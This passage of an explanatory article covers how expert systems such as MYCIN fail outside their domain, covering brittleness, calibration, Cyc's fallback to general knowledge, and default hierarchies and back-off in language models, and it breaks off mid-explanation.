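# Graceful degradation of expert systems outside their domain

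## Expert systems and the edge of their domain

An expert system is a computer program meant to match a human expert in a limited field, such as choosing antibiotics or working out which parts a computer order needs. Researchers built the early ones, in the 1960s and 1970s, largely from interviews with specialists, and usually came to record what they learned as "if this, then that" rules. Most specialist systems today are instead learned models, which engineers train on large numbers of examples, and the term covers both kinds here. A system's domain is the range of cases its makers built, trained and tested it to handle.

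A good expert system may match the people it imitates within its domain but fail badly just outside it, often without warning the user. A system that degrades gracefully instead loses performance or precision gradually as conditions move away from those its designers had in mind.

### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN is the early expert system with the fullest record. Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In a foreword to the group's book about MYCIN, the computer scientist Allen Newell described it as the system that launched the field.

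In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN's builders set three requirements for an expert system: it should solve problems at expert level, reason in a way people can understand, and take in new knowledge easily. They divided the program into a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of the subject, and an inference engine, which applies them. A typical rule has the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true."

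The engine mostly worked backwards through these rules. Suppose the goal is to determine whether C holds. The engine looks for a rule that concludes C and finds "if B, then C", so B becomes the new goal. It then finds "if A, then B". No rule concludes A, so the program prompts the doctor about A, and if the doctor answers yes, B and then C follow. Medical rules seldom hold without exception. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that the builders therefore gave conclusions a certainty factor, a number for the weight of the evidence, and had the engine go through all the rules bearing on a hypothesis instead of stopping at the first that succeeded. A value that no rule could establish stayed "unknown".

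The doctor used the program by answering a questionnaire. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes questions about the patient's name, sex and age, suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, after which the program recommended a course of antibiotics. The program produced English sentences, but the doctor typed only single words or standard phrases, so the builders did not have to make it understand free text.

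It also meant that MYCIN could take in only what its vocabulary covered. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, reported that the meningitis version had about a dozen types of object, some 200 attributes of those objects, 450 rules and between 500 and 1,000 separate facts. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the list of possible causes had 120 organisms, but rules tied only 25 of them directly to evidence. The program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites, antibiotics and treatments, but, as McCarthy pointed out, it could not represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

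MYCIN did well within these limits. Buchanan reports a test in which seven Stanford physicians and a student each recommended treatment for ten randomly chosen meningitis cases. Eight outside experts then judged whether these recommendations, MYCIN's, and the treatment the patients had actually received were acceptable, without knowing which came from a computer. They approved MYCIN's advice in 52 of 80 judgments, compared with 50 for the best of the Stanford faculty, 46 for the actual treatment and 24 for the student. The difference between MYCIN and the local infectious-disease experts was not statistically significant, so it is fair to say that MYCIN equalled them. However, all ten patients had meningitis, so the scores do not show what MYCIN would have recommended for someone with a different complaint.

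### The cholera patient and the car with measles

John McCarthy, who had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, gave an example of an expert system failing outside its domain. He wrote that if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then because nobody had treated the diarrhoea.

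Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, classed MYCIN as a "shallow" system because its rules linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs, with no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a treatment helps. Those links are enough to derive a drug for a bacterium, but not to work out that the patient is losing water faster than the drug works.

McCarthy also mentions the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. Given the name of a new bacterium, the program returned only "unrecognized response". The message is curt, but this failure is safer than the cholera one because the physician learns at once that the program has nothing to offer. The name of the cholera bacterium evidently passed the vocabulary check even though cholera was beyond the program's competence, and MYCIN produced advice that looked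 just like its good advice.

How much this matters depends partly on who is reading the advice. The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors. Some would have accepted it if somebody kept its database current. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy observed that a real physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. The question never had to be settled, because the builders dropped their plan to test MYCIN on hospital wards and stopped work on its knowledge base in 1978. The cholera case was a demonstration and involved no actual patient.

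Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) give an even starker example in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They suggest that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body had measles. The case is hypothetical and would not arise in a clinic, but it shows what the program is missing, because the spots match the rule and nothing in the rules requires the patient to be alive.

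### Brittleness

McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers first contemplated and usually do not recognise their own limitations. In an image that has lasted, Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that expert systems operate on a high plateau of competence until they reach the end of their knowledge, and then "fall off precipitously to levels of ultimate incompetence". They wrote that people fall off too, but more gently and from a much broader plateau.

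Brittleness in this sense, used from here on, means good performance inside the domain followed by a sudden, large loss just outside it. This is narrower than McCarthy's sense, because a program could be very hard to extend and still decline gently on unfamiliar cases. The plateau was a metaphor, not a finding. The paper's one graph of performance plots it against the amount of knowledge in a program, not distance from the domain, and the paper gives no measurements of how fast programs or people get worse.

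The reasons to expect a narrow plateau are easier to document. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competent performance, so builders had little reason to add more. Adding rules was also slow. Buchanan cites an estimate of about two new rules a week for one system, once its builders had found and corrected the errors. INTERNIST, an unusually broad diagnostic program, covered about 500 diagnoses, or roughly 30% of internal medicine, after more than ten years of work by a senior internist and his colleagues.

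An organisation could extend an expert system's domain if it was willing to put in the work. The computer manufacturer DEC used a rule-based program called R1, later XCON, to configure customers' orders. Bobrow and colleagues report that it grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years. About 35% of the added rules dealt with new types of machine. These rules widened the program's domain, but they would not by themselves have made its performance decline more gradually outside that domain.

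### Four kinds of decline

"Performance" runs together several things that can fall separately. An invented case will help to keep them apart.

Suppose a hospital on an island has a program that identifies snakes from photographs. The island has twenty species, two of them vipers, and the engineers trained the program on thousands of pictures of all twenty. A dock worker comes in with a snakebite and a photograph of the snake. It is a viper that came from another continent in a shipping container, and the training data contain no pictures of its species.

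The program can output only twenty species names, and none of them is right for such snakes, so its species-level accuracy on them is zero, however good its training. Its family-level accuracy might still be high if it usually mistakes foreign vipers for local ones.

Specificity is how much detail an answer gives. "Viper" is less specific than the name of a species, but here it would be true, and it would be useful because the doctor would learn that the snake was venomous. "Snake" would also be true but no use to the doctor. A program can always make its answers more accurate by making them vaguer, so neither accuracy nor specificity means much without the other.

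Certainty is how strongly the system believes an answer of a given specificity. Say the program assigns 40% to one local viper, 35% to the other, and spreads the remaining 25% over the harmless species. Its certainty that the snake is a viper is then the sum of the two viper figures:

P(viper) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75

A broader answer is always at least as probable as any narrower answer it contains. So the same output may identify a family with reasonable confidence even if the species is too uncertain to act on.

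A system is aware that it is outside its domain, in a sense that does not imply a mind, if some part of its output changes because the case is foreign. Low certainty alone does not qualify. A blurred photograph of a local viper might also produce 40% and 35%, and the doctor would then need a better photograph. No photograph will help with the snake from the container, and the doctor should telephone a specialist abroad. Because the percentages are identical, she can tell the two cases apart only with a separate signal.

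The worst combination is for accuracy to fall while the program's confidence stays high and it gives no warning, as when it wrongly names a local viper with 95% confidence. This is a silent failure, a wrong output with no sign that it is unreliable. MYCIN's cholera advice was also a silent failure, since it specified a drug and a duration as if the case were routine. Buchanan writes that MYCIN did warn users when too many facts were missing to reach reliable conclusions. But this safeguard checked only the amount of information, and a doctor can supply plenty of information about a case that the rules do not fit.

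### Calibration, distribution shift and two kinds of domain

Whether the 95% deserves any trust is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

If a program is well calibrated, about 950 of every 1,000 answers it gives at 95% confidence should be right. Calibration always depends on the set of cases, so the same program can be well calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another. Suppose the snake program gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence for bites from island snakes, and 950 are right. Then 100 patients arrive with bites from foreign snakes, and the program names a local species at 95% confidence for each. Accuracy over all 1,100 answers drops to 950 in 1,100, or about 86%, which looks like mild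 overconfidence even though every answer for a foreign bite was wrong.

MYCIN's certainty factors don't even allow this test as they stand, since they were measures of evidence and not probabilities.

The arrival of the containers is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a learned system was trained on and those it meets in use. If x is a photograph and y is the species in it, the joint distribution P(x, y) in use differs from the one in training. Shifts vary in size. A wet year that makes one local species more common and a new camera at the hospital are also shifts, but neither necessarily introduces a species the program has no name for.

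A domain therefore means something different for the two kinds of expert system. With a rule base, part of the domain's boundary is written down. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends MYCIN's method for problems that fit a "closed world" with a bounded vocabulary, and anyone can check what is on a list of 120 organisms. The rest of the boundary consists of unwritten assumptions, such as that the patient is a person or that somebody else is looking after the diarrhoea. Bobrow and colleagues noticed that the explicit representations in systems like MYCIN often left out the limits of the knowledge they expressed.

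A trained model has no such list of permitted inputs. The usual image classifier accepts any picture of the right size, so a snake classifier given a photograph of a teapot will still produce twenty snake probabilities that add up to one. The boundary of its domain lies where the training cases thin out. That boundary is gradual, and its location depends on which differences between pictures the model has learned to detect. Many current specialist systems are also built by training a general model on very broad material, then adapting and testing it for a narrow job, so the range of their training can be very different from the range of uses they have been tested for.

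### Losing a part and leaving the domain

In its older engineering sense, graceful degradation describes a damaged machine that keeps doing the task its designers planned for, such as an aircraft that flies on after losing an engine or a network that slows down when a cable breaks. An expert system at the edge of its domain is undamaged but faces a task it was not designed for.

MYCIN shows that an expert system can cope well with the loss of a part and still fail outside its domain. Buchanan describes redundancy as the basic protection against uncertainty in expert systems, because when many items of evidence or chains of rules support the same conclusion, a few missing or mistaken ones do little harm. Redundancy does not help MYCIN with cholera, because every chain of rules in the program leaves out the diarrhoea, and so would another hundred rules of the same kind.

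### What a system should do at the edge

People who accept that expert systems fail in this way still disagree about how to fix the problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted programs to fall back on increasingly general knowledge when their specialised knowledge ran out, as they thought people do. A program containing the fact that only living things get diseases would not diagnose the car.

Another view is that the system's knowledge can stay the same, but it should answer "viper" when the evidence no longer supports naming a species. This is less work for the builders, but the 75% figure must be reliable for foreign snakes, and calibration on island snakes does not guarantee that.

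A third camp would have the system abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person or another system. Buchanan invoked Socrates, who saw knowing when not to claim expertise as a mark of wisdom. Abstaining is difficult because the program must recognize when a case is outside its domain, and someone must be available to take the case.

The remaining view is that learned systems may need none of this, because sudden failure outside the domain was a defect of hand-written rules. On this view, a model trained on enough varied material gets worse gradually as cases become less familiar. Only measuring how trained models behave can settle whether that is true. The snake program gives one reason for caution, since its probabilities must add up to one across twenty names even when all twenty are wrong.

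## The view that a system should fall back on more general knowledge

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems fail so badly outside their domains because they have nothing to fall back on. In the mid-1980s he started Cyc, a project at the research company MCC to build a very large knowledge base of facts and rules of thumb about the everyday world. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, justified the project by pointing to how people cope with the unexpected. They wrote that people whose expert knowledge does not fit a situation draw on more and more general knowledge, but do so reluctantly because it is less powerful.

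On this view, knowledge forms a hierarchy, from specialised, powerful layers at the top to general, weak ones at the bottom, the lowest being common sense. A fallback is the more general model, answer or action that a system uses when its specialised knowledge no longer applies. Each lower layer is less powerful, but the system can still use it, so its performance should decline in stages.

### Why specialised knowledge comes first

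Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that systems need specialised knowledge even if general knowledge applies everywhere. Their Knowledge Principle holds that a system performs a difficult task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it has about that task, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. Only a small part of this knowledge can be generalised to other fields without losing most of its power.

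Their best evidence came from DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford built to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, they counted how many structures the program still had to consider as they gave it more knowledge:

| Knowledge available to DENDRAL | Candidate structures |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
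| The above, plus how many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| The above, plus rules of thumb for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| The above, plus first principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| The above, plus rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

The table, read from the bottom up, also shows the effect of removing knowledge. Without the NMR rules, the program goes from a single answer to more than a million candidates. Its remaining knowledge is correct, but a chemist could do little with the result. The size of each step depends on the order in which the builders added the knowledge, so the figures do not measure the value of each kind by itself. They do show that a system can have sound general knowledge beneath its specialised rules and still lose nearly all its usefulness when those rules stop applying.

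Lenat and Feigenbaum also described three thresholds in the amount a system knows about a task. Below the Well-Formedness Threshold, the system cannot formulate the problem. From there up to the Competence Threshold, the level of a typical practitioner, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last. Above the Competence Threshold, further knowledge is useful mainly for rare cases. Beyond the Total Expert Threshold, the system already handles almost all of those cases, and more knowledge adds even less. They placed human experts between the Competence and Total Expert Thresholds.

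The thresholds could explain why performance might fall steeply. If an unfamiliar case made half of a system's rules irrelevant, a system only slightly above the Competence Threshold would drop into the range where each piece of knowledge matters most. The program that diagnosed a car with measles was below even the Well-Formedness Threshold for that case, since it had no way to represent whether the patient was alive. This argument is an extrapolation, because Lenat and Feigenbaum did not apply the thresholds to unfamiliar cases.

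### The Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis is that, in unfamiliar cases, intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields, or both. They considered this consistent with the Knowledge Principle because they still expected most of a system's power to come from knowledge of its own task.

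Lenat and colleagues had divided general knowledge into three sources. One is the factual knowledge in an encyclopedia. Another is common sense, which they described as what the encyclopedia's writers assume the reader already knows, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. Cyc's staff collected this by going through articles sentence by sentence and writing down what the writer had assumed in each one. For example, if an article mentions that coke is consumed to turn ore into metal, the reader should be able to infer that coke and ore are each worth less than the metal.

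The remaining source is all of a person's specific knowledge about other subjects, which becomes general when the person uses it by analogy. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of the disease as an enemy, and so consider containing the infection or giving it a small opening to learn how it behaves.

Cyc was to draw analogies using "frames", which are records of concepts, and "slots", which are the named properties in each record. In an analogy between medicine and war, bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, drugs to weapons and infection to invasion. The program looks for something on one side that has no counterpart on the other. If it has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no similar medical rule, it can propose one by replacing each military term with its medical counterpart.

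This substitution does not make the new rule true. Lenat and colleagues noted that juries have twelve members and doughnuts come in twelves, which is a match between two slots but a useless one. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that analogies often work anyway because similar things frequently have similar causes, and a shared cause tends to produce further similarities that nobody has noticed yet. They added that analogy is most useful in moderately novel situations, which implies that even this fallback gets weaker as cases become less familiar.

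The Breadth Hypothesis had less hard evidence behind it than the Knowledge Principle, and Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that they would otherwise have called it the Breadth Principle. They pointed to the limits of existing programs. A language program has to know the sizes of things to understand that "the box is in the pen" refers to an enclosure while "the ink is in the pen" refers to a writing implement. Lenat's own discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, stalled because they started with too little knowledge. These cases show that programs fail for lack of general knowledge, but not that a program with more of it would decline gradually. Lenat and colleagues admitted that they found it hard to give an example of problem-solving by distant analogy that did not look contrived, and left that idea to be tested by Cyc's eventual performance.

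### An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit

Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrate the hierarchy with an engineer who must find the fault in an unfamiliar circuit. They list what she can draw on but do not explain how much each item helps, so suppose the circuit belongs to an amplifier that produces no sound.

An engineer who knew the model might recognise the symptom and go straight to the part that usually fails. An engineer who doesn't know it, but has repaired other products from the same company, can guess at the layout and at which parts are likely to have worn out. Guessing this way is still quick and may lead her to a single component, but it will mislead her wherever the company changed its design.

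She can also use circuit analysis and handbook data on the components. She calculates the voltage expected at each point, measures the actual voltage, and follows any discrepancy back to its source. This works for any circuit whose layout she can trace, and it can still identify the faulty component. However, it is slower and doesn't use any knowledge of this model's peculiarities.

A repair technician who has only general knowledge of electronics knows that an amplifier needs a power supply, an input signal and a working output stage. She can test these in turn and replace the board that fails. The customer gets a working amplifier, but she cannot say which part of the board was at fault.

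The next level down is common sense. If she thinks of electricity as water in pipes, she can look for leaks and breaks. She may find a snapped wire this way, but she will not find a fault inside a chip. If she knows only that the amplifier is an electrical device, she can turn it off and on a few times. If she knows only that it is a mechanical object, she can shake it or hit it. Any of these might bring the sound back without giving her a diagnosis, and hitting the amplifier might break something else.

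Finally, she can look for analogies. If her car's engine last failed because the tank was empty, that would remind her to check the power supply before taking anything apart. Lenat and Feigenbaum also mention a failed love and a broken arm as more distant analogies, but they do not explain how either would help her repair a circuit, and it is hard to see how they would.

Her answers become less specific as she moves down to more general knowledge, from a component to a board to no diagnosis at all, but other aspects of her performance do not decline in the same order. Circuit analysis is slower than experience with similar products but may well be more accurate. The lowest layers are quick and take little effort, but they are not necessarily safe. A hierarchy of knowledge can therefore make the decline more gradual in one respect and worse in another, so a designer has to decide which losses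 the user can tolerate.

The example also assumes that the engineer knows from the start that the circuit is unfamiliar. It leaves out the case in which she confidently replaces the wrong part because the amplifier looks like one she knows.

### Causal models behind surface rules

A hierarchy that goes down to common sense is expensive to build. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a useful one would need somewhat under a million frames, which would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They also doubted that anyone could get the same result cheaply by connecting hundreds of existing expert systems. Each system relied on simplifications that suited its own task, and the knowledge needed to join them would amount to most of common sense.

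Other researchers in the 1980s proposed adding only a causal model of the device or body that the rules were about. Luc Steels named such programs in *Second Generation Expert Systems* (1985). A second-generation system first tries its surface rules, which connect symptoms directly to faults, as MYCIN's did. If these do not solve the problem, it reasons from the causal model and can turn what it finds into a new surface rule.

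In the cholera case, the model would have to include the facts that diarrhoea removes water from the body, that losing too much water is fatal, and that an antibiotic does not replace it. A program could work out from these facts that the patient needs fluids, even if no specialist had given it a rule about cholera.

Randall Davis built a program along these lines for digital circuits, described in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (1984). The program used a description of how a circuit's components were connected and what each one did to work out what the circuit should produce. It then compared this with the actual output and traced the difference back to components that could have caused it. It started with simplifying assumptions, such as that the wiring matched the diagram. If no fault consistent with these assumptions explained the symptoms, it dropped one and searched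 a wider range of faults. For example, a blob of solder joining two neighbouring pins makes a connection that isn't in the wiring diagram. The program could find this fault only after it dropped the assumption that the diagram was right and checked which pins were physically close together.

Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1983), in *Deep Versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, argued that a program does not need to consult the deeper model while it is working. In their view, builders can extract everything in the model that matters for diagnosis and put it into the surface knowledge beforehand, and the resulting program would efficiently solve every diagnostic problem within its scope. This seems right for the cases the builders had in mind when they did the extraction. But a fallback is meant for cases outside that scope, and there the program can use only the knowledge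 the builders put in.

A causal model also describes the world at a particular level of detail. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a program that schedules milling machines in a factory, where somebody accidentally drills a hole through one machine's base plate. Most people would see that the machine can still be used for large parts but not for small ones, which might fall through the hole. The program cannot infer this because it represents the base plate, if at all, as a solid slab. It would need more detailed knowledge of the machine than it has. "Falling back" is therefore a slightly misleading description of what people do, since they also turn to more detailed knowledge when they need it.

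### Common sense as a skill

Brachman and Levesque (2021) agree in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that expertise needs common sense behind it, but they think projects like Cyc have concentrated too much on storing facts. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to pursue ordinary practical goals. They see a program that draws conclusions from a large store of facts as a kind of calculator. The user chooses the question, decides which facts are relevant and works out what to do with the answer, so the user still supplies most of the common sense.

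Proponents of this view observe that people spend much of the day on routine, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. When something unusual happens, people first turn to common sense, using past experience to quickly find a plausible explanation or a sensible next step. They turn to slower, more careful analysis only if this fails.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's hierarchy suggests that the engineer would turn to common sense, its weakest layer, after her knowledge of electronics had failed. Brachman and Levesque instead put common sense right after routine, because it is fast and often good enough. A sensible engineer checks that the amplifier is plugged in before she calculates any voltages. So the order in which a system tries its layers should probably depend on how much time and effort each attempt takes, as well as on how specialised the knowledge is.

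In their book *Machines like Us*, Brachman and Levesque give the example of a self-driving car that comes to a traffic light stuck on red. The car can follow a lane, avoid obstacles and plan a route, but it waits at the light indefinitely. A human driver would soon realise what had happened and find a way around it. Adding the fact that traffic lights sometimes break would help only if the car used it at the right moment, after an unusually long wait, and not at every red light.

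Falling back on more general knowledge still leaves a difficulty, because the system must first notice that something unusual is happening. Brachman and Levesque say that earlier AI research had not addressed when and how common sense comes into play, and they list the mechanism for invoking it among their open questions. They were writing before the large language models of the past few years, which have absorbed far more everyday knowledge than the systems they criticised. Their question still applies to those models because it concerns how a system uses its knowledge, not how much it has.

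### Objections from context and from human skill

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith doubted that anyone could write down the lower layers of general knowledge. His paper *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* appeared in 1991 in volume 47 of *Artificial Intelligence*, directly after a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. Smith argued that what a representation means depends on the circumstances in which someone uses it and on that user's involvement with the things it represents. If so, everyday knowledge would not consist of a million separate statements that a team could record once and apply anywhere.

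He also thought that Lenat and Feigenbaum underestimated the work of ontology, deciding what kinds of things a system should recognise in the world. Copeland (1997) takes up this criticism in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*. Lenat's team had spent most of its first five years on the problem, and Copeland thought they had barely begun to solve it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had already replied to such objections in their 1987 paper by treating them as engineering problems. They wrote that Cyc did not need to see or feel as long as it could represent perception and emotion in enough detail to understand people who do. If something proved awkward to represent, the team would add new machinery for it, and they would learn from the articles they were working through how much was necessary. They did not require the whole knowledge base to be consistent, and pointed out that physics advanced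 for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light.

Cyc later acquired a more direct way of dealing with context, placing every assertion in one or more explicit contexts (Lenat, 1995). A context can be as brief as one point in a conversation, where it is clear what "now" and "it" refer to. An assertion can move from one context to another, but the system must then carry over any assumptions the two contexts do not share. In *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990), John McCarthy wrote that Smith's article, despite its polemics, left the impression that the two sides' approaches were significantly compatible.

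Explicit contexts answer part of Smith's objection, because they let a system record that a statement holds only under certain conditions. The system still has to determine which conditions hold in a given case. MYCIN's builders could have recorded that the advice about tetracycline assumed somebody else was replacing the patient's fluids, but this would have prevented the error only if the program had checked whether anyone was doing so. Contexts also do not address Smith's point that Cyc takes no part in the world it describes.

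Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, challenged the account of human expertise that the hierarchy relies on. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes learning a skill as a gradual move away from rules. A beginner at chess follows rules about matters such as piece values and control of the centre. A more experienced player sees that the king's side is weak, and a master simply sees the right move. The Dreyfuses see no reason to believe that the master's choice involves the beginner's rules or any others. They also think that rules cannot capture the everyday understanding people use to handle objects and deal with each other. If they are right, a program that falls back from specialised rules to common-sense rules would not copy what makes people flexible.

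The Dreyfuses concede, however, that when skilled people face an entirely novel situation in an intellectual field, their behaviour does seem at least roughly describable as reasoning from a theory of the field. Their argument is therefore strongest for situations that resemble ones the expert has met before, and much weaker for the unfamiliar situations that a fallback is meant to handle. They also say that an expert who goes back to the old rules performs as haltingly as an advanced beginner, which is a real loss, but the kind of limited loss that graceful degradation calls for.

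A defender of Cyc could also reply that a program does not have to work the way people do. This is true, but it removes Lenat's main reason for expecting the hierarchy to work, which was that people seem to use one. The case for the hierarchy would then depend on how well such programs perform.

The Dreyfuses did not think learning from examples solved the problem either. Two neural networks can agree on every training case and respond completely differently to new ones, depending on details such as their initial settings. The Dreyfuses retell what they call a legend about an army network that learned to distinguish woods with hidden tanks from woods without them. It failed on new photographs because it had learned to detect shadows. All the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day, and the others on a cloudy one. Whether or not this happened, it shows a risk for the fallback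 view, because the broader pattern a learned system relies on may not be a more general version of what its builders wanted it to learn.

### When to change layers

None of these proposals fully explains how a system would determine when to stop using its specialised knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded this as a matter of more knowledge. The program would choose a strategy, monitor its progress, and switch when other knowledge indicated that it should. They preferred to leave the question of how it would find the relevant pieces among a million until Cyc was large enough to show what the problem was like.

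The simplest method is to move down to a more general layer whenever the one above gives no answer. This would have helped MYCIN with the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, whose name matched nothing in its vocabulary, but not with cholera, because its rules did give an answer. Nor would it help the program that identifies island snakes. That program always produces a species name, so it would never use its general knowledge, even if it contained everything an encyclopedia has on foreign vipers. In specialist models adapted from general ones, the general and specialised knowledge occupy the same network, so there may be no identifiable point at which the system passes from one to the other.

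Davis's program had a better signal, since it gave up an assumption when every available explanation conflicted with the measurements. That works only for systems that make predictions precise enough for measurements to contradict. A circuit model predicts a value at each output, which a technician can check within seconds, whereas MYCIN did not predict how the patient would be the next morning.

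Another option is to apply the general layer to every case as a check on the specialised one. The rule that only living things get diseases would then rule out measles in a car, whatever the skin-disease rules concluded. But part of the value of expert knowledge is that it contradicts what a layperson would expect. Doctors treat some allergies by giving patients small doses of the substance they are allergic to, which a common-sense check might well forbid. Letting general knowledge always prevail would therefore lose some of the system's expertise inside its domain, but the check has no effect unless it can sometimes overrule the specialised knowledge. The system needs to estimate how reliable its specialised knowledge is for each case, and it has the least basis for doing so when the case is outside its domain.

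## Formal schemes for moving from specialised to general knowledge

A program with both specialised and general knowledge needs a rule for how much to rely on each in a given case. Researchers have expressed several such rules mathematically. The simplest rules depend only on whether a piece of specialised knowledge matches the case. Later ones also depend on how much data that knowledge came from, or how far the case is from that data.

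### Default hierarchies

*Escaping Brittleness*, a 1986 chapter by the computer scientist John Holland, is about classifier systems, which are programs that learn their own if-then rules. In a passage that Bull quotes in *Learning Classifier Systems*, Holland and his co-authors wrote that such systems could perform and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems.

They put much of this hope in default hierarchies, in which a general rule acts unless a more specific rule also matches. Suppose the island hospital writes rules for identifying a snake from what a nurse can see. The local vipers have broad heads and slit pupils. Most of the harmless species have narrow heads, but one flattens its head to look like a viper, and the nurse can tell it apart by its round pupils.

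| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snake | Treat as harmless |
| 2 | Snake with a broad head | Treat as venomous |
| 3 | Snake with a broad head and round pupils | Treat as harmless |

| Snake brought in | Rules that match | Rule that acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow head, round pupils | 1 | 1 | Harmless |
| Broad head, slit pupils | 1 and 2 | 2 | Venomous |
| Broad head, round pupils | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | Harmless |

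These rules can work for species that nobody on the island has seen. If the viper from the shipping container has a broad head and slit pupils, rule 2 correctly classifies it as venomous. But rule 3, which describes a peculiarity of one local species, overrides rule 2 wherever its conditions match. If the foreign viper has round pupils, rule 3 applies and the hospital treats a venomous bite as harmless.

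Holland did not want programmers to write the hierarchy by hand. He explained how a program might build one in a paper that opens the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (Grefenstette, 1985). Each rule has a strength, s, which estimates how useful it has been. When several rules match, the program calculates a bid for each one and lets the highest bidder act:

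bid = c × r × s

Here r is the rule's specificity, the number of features in its condition, and c is a constant such as 1/8. If all three snake rules have a strength of 80, their bids are 10, 20 and 30, so the most specific matching rule acts. But if rule 3 made enough mistakes for its strength to fall to 48, its bid would be 18, and rule 2 would act instead with its bid of 20.

The program subtracts the winning bid from that rule's strength and adds any reward that follows. It also passes the bid back to the earlier rules that set up the situation, so that they share in later success. A general rule can survive many mistakes if it gets enough reward on other cases, and exceptions help it survive. When the harmless mimic comes in, for example, rule 3 beats rule 2, which saves rule 2 from losing 20 points of strength for no reward.

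Holland expected programs to keep adding exceptions to their rules, and then exceptions to those exceptions, as errors turned up. He argued that this would take fewer rules than describing every case in full.

Holyoak, Koh and Nisbett (1987), in *Conditioning and Learning Within Rule-Based Default Hierarchies*, used the same idea to explain how rats learn. A rat might learn the default rule "if there is a tone, expect a shock" and the exception "if there is a tone and a light, expect no shock". They cite an experiment by Kamin in which rats that had learned to fear a noise showed less fear the first time a light came with it, before they could have learned that no shock would follow. Holyoak and his colleagues thought this looked more like an inference than the gradual weakening of an association. In their simulation, an exception suppressed the default whenever both matched, and specificity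 was not part of the bid.

Getting default hierarchies to form by themselves proved difficult. Wilson, in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, found that competitive bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged default hierarchies, though they would form under a somewhat different algorithm. He used a simplified classifier system, which may not behave like the standard one. According to *XCS-DH*, a later paper on adding default hierarchies to the most popular classifier system, researchers gave up on them because it was hard to work out which rules deserved credit for a result. A person can still write a default hierarchy by hand, but must then think of the exceptions in advance, which Holland hoped to avoid.

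### Back-off and interpolation in language models

A rule in a default hierarchy either matches or does not, and a rule based on one case can override one based on thousands. Statistical language models, which estimate how likely each word is to come next, address this by counting cases.

An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it. A longer context is usually more informative, but it is also less likely to have occurred in the training text. Teh (2006), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes*, trained models on about 14 million words of news, with a vocabulary of 17,964 words. That vocabulary allows more than 300 million two-word contexts, so most of them cannot have occurred in the training text. A model based on raw frequencies would also give zero probability to any word that had not followed a particular context in training.

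In *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component* (Katz, 1987), Slava Katz described a solution that IBM used in its speech recognisers. His method, now known as back-off, uses the longest context for which it has data. Write u for the context, w for the next word, and u′ for the context without its earliest word. In its basic form, the method is:

- If w has followed u in the training text, P(w | u) is its frequency after u, reduced slightly.
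- If not, P(w | u) = α(u) × P(w | u′).

The reduction leaves some probability for words that have never followed u, and α(u) scales their estimates so that the probabilities sum to one. If w has not followed u′ either, the model drops another word.

Interpolation uses the shorter context even when the longer one has data. In Teh's model, the prediction is:

P(w | u) = [c(u,w) − d × t(u,w)] / [θ + c(u)] + λ(u) × P(w | u′)

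λ(u) = [θ + d × t(u)] / [θ + c(u)]

Here c(u) is the number of times the context u occurred, and c(u,w) is the number of times w followed it. The parameters θ and d control how much probability goes to the shorter context. The model infers t. In a simpler version, t(u,w) is 1 if w has ever followed u and 0 otherwise, so t(u) is the number of different words that have followed u.

The quantity λ(u) is the weight on more general knowledge. With θ = 1 and d = 0.5, chosen for illustration, it takes these values:

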